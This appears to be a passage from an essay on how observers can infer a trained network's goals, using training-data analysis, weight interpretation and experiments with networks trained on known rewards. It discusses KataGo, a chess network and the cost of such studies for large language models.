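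An observer with the training data can predict where mistakes are likely before seeing any. He can count how often large rings occurred in KataGo's training games, or check whether a useful cue and the real cause of success ever appeared without each other. He can also identify which goals would have earned the same reward throughout training and so can't be distinguished by the network's behaviour in training.

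The weights provide a different kind of evidence from behaviour, because two networks with the same policy can compute it differently. Ruoss and colleagues' chess network is an unusually clear case, because its goal comes from a separate rule for picking moves. Reading that rule is enough to reject the theory that the program is trying to lose and failing. Most networks have no such separate rule, so an observer has to decode what seem to be beliefs or plans, then edit them to see whether the behaviour changes. This still assumes the observer has interpreted the decoded quantities correctly.

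Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational, even though behaviour alone can't settle either question. They conclude that people must share normative assumptions. These assumptions give observers of people an advantage over observers of networks, because there is less reason to trust the assumptions when they are applied to a network.

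With networks, a researcher can partly replace these assumptions with an experiment. He could train many networks with different known rewards, confirm with separate tests that each had learned the intended goal, and fit a planner to most of them. If the planner then recovered the goals of the remaining networks, he could apply it to a similar network whose goal he didn't know. The training would supply the known rewards that Shah and colleagues' first set of assumptions requires. This experiment is affordable for networks that play Pong or Sokoban, but training many copies of a leading language model would be far too expensive for most researchers, and outsiders often have no access to such a model's weights or training data.
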